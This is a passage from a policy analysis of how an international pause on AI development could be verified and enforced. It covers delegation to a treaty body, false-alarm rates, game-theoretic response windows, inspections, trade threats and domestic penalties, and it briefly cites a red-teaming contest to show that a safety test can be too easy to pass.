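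### What would AI proposals delegate?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the most detailed design. Its technical body would coordinate monitoring and could order a pause in a worrying training run. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, could veto anything the technical body did and would make its own decisions by consensus. The drafters argue that a two-member council reflects who has power over AI, and that an agreement with fewer members is easier to adapt.

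In some places the need for consensus protects the pause. A medium-sized training run would require written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, so either could block it. The head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

The draft would also require both governments to agree to a *challenge inspection*, a visit to a suspected site at short notice, so a government that was cheating could veto a visit to its secret data centre. The draft borrows the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. The convention's rule is better for a pause, but it is untested, because Scher notes that no country has ever asked for a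 challenge inspection. He suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches instead.

The Council would also decide whether a country had broken the agreement, and the accused country could presumably block that decision too. Under the draft, each government could still act on its own "credible evidence", if necessary with cyberattacks or military strikes, and the Council would review the action afterwards. A government could therefore decide for itself whether another had broken the agreement in the cases where the two disagreed most.

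Deciding whether AI development is safe enough to resume is harder than deciding whether somebody has cheated, because even well-informed people may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. An expert council could make the decision, much as a central bank sets interest rates. Finke thinks the experts might weigh mass unemployment against the risk of rogue AI differently from the governments, or be more or less cautious than all of them. Governments that expected this would be less willing to join.

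The new organisation in his plan would therefore only propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which makes it an agent rather than a trustee in Majone's terms. A government that wanted to restart could reject every proposal until the five-year agreement expired, and then refuse to extend it.

Governments could instead agree on a specific safety test in advance, which would leave the experts less to argue about. But a test can be too easy to pass. Finke describes one in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When anybody could try, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A body that had lifted a pause after the first round would have lifted it too early.

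When to start the pause should be the easiest decision to delegate, because neither government wants to stop first. The draft agreement gives countries 120 days to register their large groups of chips and move them to monitored sites. An outside body could then confirm that both governments had finished and announce the date when both must stop.

Britain's plan is much less ambitious. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to secure while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and the public can be confident that AI does good. Britain's AI Security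 Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

The announcement does not mention a pause or a body to judge whether countries comply. Independent checks would cover part of the first power, collecting data, and would apply to companies, not governments. The G20 has no permanent staff to do more. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on this but needs the support of the United States and China. Both countries belong to the G20, which gives the plan one advantage over an agreement among Western allies.

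### How often would an alarm be right?

Any body that looks for cheating will sometimes accuse an honest country. Suppose 5% of countries are cheating, and the body's methods catch 90% of them but also wrongly flag 5% of the honest countries. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 checks.

| | Checks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| State is cheating | 50 | 45 |
| State is honest | 950 | 47.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 92.5 |

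Only 45 of the 92.5 alarms, about 49%, are correct. Honest states far outnumber cheats, so they set off slightly more of the alarms.

In the first section's game, a government for which racing alone was worth 2 preferred to stay paused if its rival was more than 50% likely to be pausing too. After one alarm that chance is 51%, just enough for the government to stay paused. If racing alone were worth 2.5, the government would need a chance of about 67%, so it would restart even though the alarm was about as likely to be false as true.

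A second check makes a finding of cheating much more reliable. If inspectors visit after every alarm, and their visits have the same error rates as the first check, about 94% of the countries that fail both are cheating. But the two checks together catch only 81% of cheats. The improvement is also smaller if the same harmless activity, such as an unusual scientific calculation, can set off both checks.

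More frequent checks produce more false alarms. A body that checked an honest country every month would raise at least one false alarm in about 46% of years. An automatic rule that ended the pause at the first alarm would probably end it within two years even if nobody cheated. The body's staff could safely be allowed to raise an alarm and order an inspection, but ending the pause should require confirmation that the alarm was real.

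### Objections to an outside body

The United States and China would probably refuse to join a body that could order them to stay paused, but they might let one investigate accusations of cheating. Each government could keep the right to resume while agreeing that neutral investigators would publish their findings on any accusation without needing anyone's permission. A president could still resume against those findings, but would no longer have the accusation as an excuse. Such a body would have less power than Rogoff's central banker, but it would address the false accusations that have been the weak point of most versions of the pledge.

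Governments could put pressure on the investigators. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, two years after its members unanimously reappointed him. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. AI companies could also influence the experts, many of whom would have worked for these companies or would hope to in future.

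The draft agreement gives the head of its technical body a four-year term that the Council can renew once, so anyone who wanted a second term would have to please both Washington and Beijing. A single longer term would remove that incentive, which is why members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve eight years and cannot be reappointed. Rivalry between the two governments also offers some protection, because each would watch for signs that the other had won over the staff.

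Speed is a more serious problem. The IAEA's board took three years to deal with Iran's case, which would be far too long for AI. The draft agreement would require a country to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling. But inspectors might need much longer to investigate a well-hidden training run. Governments could limit the damage by allowing a temporary suspension in the meantime, like the 60 days in the model clause, though a dishonest government could abuse it.

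The best evidence of cheating may also be secret. An American agency that learned of a hidden Chinese data centre from a spy would not want to tell a body with Chinese staff. The draft makes this worse by requiring the technical body to pass everything it receives to both governments, so the Chinese government would learn of a tip about a Chinese site before inspectors arrived there.

A government can instead use its intelligence to tell inspectors where to look, and let them gather evidence that everyone can see. In 1993 the IAEA's board saw American satellite images of suspicious sites in North Korea, and the agency demanded access. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments learned a good deal from that response, and no spy was exposed. For this to work with AI, the body would have to be able to hide the source of a tip from the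 country the tip is about.

Independent inspectors can also catch mistakes in secret intelligence. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The agency was right, but its findings did not stop the United States and Britain from invading Iraq less than two weeks later.

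A government determined to restart AI development could ignore a verdict in the same way, but others might not. Allied governments control much of the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and could refuse to sell to a country that restarted without cause. Members of Congress could cite the verdict when voting on whether to extend a suspension. A verdict would have the least effect on a government that already had the chips it needed and expected its new systems to make it too powerful for anyone else to constrain.

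## How much must a broken pledge cost if cheating can be seen and answered?

A critical verdict, a lost election and a chip embargo all punish a government after it has broken its word. Many arms control scholars would put less weight on such penalties. They think a pledge lasts because each side can detect cheating and respond to it in time, and that audience costs help only a little, if at all.

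### Cooperation between enemies

In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) calls the most important book on the subject. They defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. Two sides that distrust each other can still cooperate if they share an interest, such as avoiding a war neither wants.

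Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, used the example of the nuclear powers, which had stopped testing in 1958 without signing an agreement or allowing inspections. He thought each side held back partly because the other would probably resume testing if it did, and he called this expectation the main sanction behind any arms control agreement.

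The halt in nuclear testing ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a large series of tests it had prepared in secret. The United States resumed testing two weeks later. Soviet leaders must have expected that response, but it did not deter them. A threat to resume deters only a rival that would rather keep the pause than restart with a short head start.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied reciprocity more generally in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another repeatedly. The winner was *tit for tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won again in a second, larger tournament.

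Repeating the game from the first section can give a government reason to keep its pledge. Suppose it gets 3 each month from a shared pause, 4 from racing alone and 1 when both sides race. If it cheats and its rival resumes racing a month later for good, it gains 1 in the first month and loses 2 in every later month, compared with keeping the pause. It will keep its word if it values each month at least a third as much as the month before.

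A slower response can still deter a patient government. A government that values each month at 90% of the month before would keep its word if the rival took ten months to respond, but not eleven. This assumes that the rival can always respond eventually. If a secret programme could gain a decisive lead first, the rival would have no effective threat left.

### What detection is worth

Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection is unlikely to deter a government from cheating unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. World opinion might turn against it, and the injured country might react politically. That country might also take military measures to restore the position it would have held without the agreement, or go further. In an AI pause, restoring that position would mean restarting development.

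In the simplest version of this rule, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating. The opportunist in the earlier signalling example gained 5 by cheating, so the penalty must exceed 6.25 if its rival has an 80% chance of catching it, and 25 if the chance is only 20%.

These figures assume that the opportunist keeps its gain even if the rival catches it. A rival that finds out early enough can take the gain away by restarting. In the example, the opportunist gets 15 from undetected cheating, 10 from keeping the pledge and 0 when both sides race. With an 80% chance of a timely response, cheating yields only 3 on average, so the opportunist keeps the pledge without any further penalty.

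| Chance that the rival catches the cheat | Penalty needed if the cheat keeps its gain | Penalty needed if the rival restarts in time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | More than 6.25 | None |
| 50% | More than 10 | None |
| 20% | More than 25 | More than 10 |
| 10% | More than 50 | More than 35 |

The threat of a response is enough on its own to deter cheating whenever the chance of discovering it in time is above one in three. A government with good inspectors and the means to restart quickly would therefore not need to worry much about whether its rival's citizens punish broken promises.

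But governments do not always respond to cheating they detect. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The US decision not to answer China's 1993 nuclear test fits this description, although the United States also had little to gain from testing.

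### Why states refuse inspectors

Rivals seldom agree to as much inspection as they need, even though detecting cheating is useful. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. In their model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, however tempting it was to cheat.

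Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. They must therefore see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. Suppose deterrence requires a 60% chance of catching a cheat, but any inspections with more than a 40% chance would leave the inspected country open to attack. No amount of inspection would then satisfy both sides.

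Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Iraq did this because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other countries never became confident that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the American invasion in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which they could count by spying, but reached no such deal on armies and air forces.

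Inspections can also become less dangerous. Coe and Vaynman find that the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on inspections for the INF Treaty once they judged the risk mild.

An AI pause has several features that make inspections dangerous. Coe and Vaynman expect inspectors to need more access when the banned activity resembles civilian work, and expect access to be riskier when a site holds other secrets. A data centre can contain a company's most valuable models, its customers' data and military work. Counting chips would reveal less than reading code, so the two governments could reduce the danger by using less intrusive methods where these are good enough. China would probably find inspections harder to accept, because its government keeps more information secret.

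### Why time to respond runs out

Even if both sides accept inspectors, they may have less and less time to act on what the inspectors find. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader. At first, learning from the leader accounts for 81% of its progress. If only the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from it as it gets closer, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

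Now suppose both countries stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has those 12 months to find out and restart before the follower overtakes it. This is the *response window*, the time a state has to act before its rival's lead becomes decisive.

The window shrinks even if both sides honour the pause, because they keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore has more computing power from its first day. The gap between the two countries' AI stays the same, but the time the follower needs to close it falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two.

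Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for a shared pause, 3.2 for cheating without a timely response and 1 for a race. With these payoffs, cheating stops being attractive when the chance of discovery within the window reaches 32%, close to the one in three in the signalling example. A shorter window makes monitoring more expensive because inspectors must work harder to reach 32%.

Each country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. In the main example, the necessary spending reaches 1.5 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

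| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

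Matched safety research makes a shared pause safer and so more valuable. Both countries are then willing to spend more on monitoring and have less reason to cheat. When monitoring costs half as much, cooperation does not break down at month 31.8, the point after which a secret programme could not catch up before both sides were due to restart at month 36.

A two-month delay shortens the pause by eight months, which is another reason to let a government restart temporarily while an outside body investigates.

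### How far to trust the dates

The model's inputs are illustrative assumptions. Gan says that the values he gives to survival and to control of AI are not based on evidence. He takes the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model shows how a pause could run out of time, but it cannot predict when a real one would.

The results depend especially on how similar the two countries are. If the follower were six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the pause in the main example could never begin. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* puts China's actual lag at eight months.

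Even when the 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, it gives little protection against a government that cheats anyway, because that government would escape discovery about two times in three. Raising the chance of discovery to one half would cost more than either country was willing to pay, even on the first day of the pause.

Great danger can also weaken the threat to resume. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, which is much more dangerous than the main example, a race between the two countries carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. Gan finds that at this level of risk the leader would at first rather stay paused than resume in response to a secret restart, so no amount of monitoring could deter one. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, but cooperation can then be sustained only until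 month 10.4.

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the security risk of openness that Coe and Vaynman describe. At the start of the main example, monitoring already uses 57% of what each country gains from the pause. That seems high for inspectors and equipment alone, so a real pause might last longer than 18.9 months. But if inspections also exposed a country to attack or theft, it might refuse them however little they cost. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and includes no domestic penalty for cheating.

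### Could a trade threat supply the penalty?

A rival can impose a penalty itself instead of hoping that a leader's citizens will. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to be prepared to threaten "throttling" (trade restrictions) to encourage a mutual deal.

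The same threat could help keep a deal in place. If China expected to lose access to American technology whenever inspectors caught it cheating, breaking the pledge would hurt it more, whatever Chinese officials or citizens thought about the promise.

The main objection is that threats may make assurances less believable. Beijing could suspect that Washington, which already limits chip sales for other reasons, would keep restricting trade even if China paused. Cebul and colleagues blame this kind of doubt for the failure of many American threats. Beijing dismissed Amodei's September essay, which paired a slowdown with chip restrictions, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

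In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the state-run *Global Times*, Qi (2026) cited Chinese experts who thought American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China. A state newspaper might print this whatever officials privately believed, but the article still suggests that a Chinese leader who paused under a trade threat would struggle to present the pause at home as anything but a defeat.

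Beijing may also doubt that Washington would carry out the threat. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had refrained from answering Chinese cyberespionage with new export controls because it feared upsetting a trade truce. Washington might also be unwilling to risk the truce over a training run that, unlike the spying, it only suspected.

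Offering to relax existing restrictions would be more reassuring, but it could shorten the response window. Gan estimates that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would lengthen its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Selling China more chips as a reward for pausing would shorten that time, unless inspectors could keep those chips out of a secret programme.

### When tying hands still helps

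A penalty at home could make up for a shorter response window. Suppose that in Gan's main example, a government caught cheating in time also lost 0.5 in domestic support. A 26% chance of discovery would then be enough to deter it, and the shortest workable window would fall from 6.9 months to 5.4. The pause could last until about month 25, roughly as long as with matched safety research.

However, the penalty would have to fall on the follower, because the follower's secret programme leaves too little time to respond. If the follower is China, the anger of American voters would help extend the pause only if China were also running short of time to respond to an American restart. That would happen if the United States could turn its larger supply of chips into a decisive lead within a few months.

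A law can also deter cheating where foreign inspectors are not allowed, and would help most where letting them in is too dangerous. An American company planning a secret training run would have to worry about prosecutors, competitors and its own engineers, none of whom need to share the company's secrets with Beijing. China would still have to believe that American courts would enforce the law against a company that had the president's support.

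Monitoring does little to stop a country that is well ahead from openly restarting AI development. Its rival would know immediately but could respond only by racing from behind. If the leading country first had to repeal a law, the rival would at least have several months to prepare.

Tying hands can do harm if it also penalizes a justified restart. In Gan's example, a government that catches its rival cheating gets a payoff of 1 if it restarts and 0.6 if it waits. If the domestic penalty for restarting were more than 0.4, the government would wait, and its rival could cheat without fear of a response. Any penalty for restarting therefore has to lapse once there is good evidence that the rival has cheated.

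A government could also tie its hands by publicly threatening to resume if the other side cheats. In the survey experiments, voters punished leaders more reliably for failing to carry out a threat than for breaking a promise to hold back. A president who publicly promised to restart within 30 days of a confirmed violation would probably lose support by doing nothing. That would make a response more certain, which would matter more if the National Institute for Public Policy is right that Washington tends to overlook cheating.
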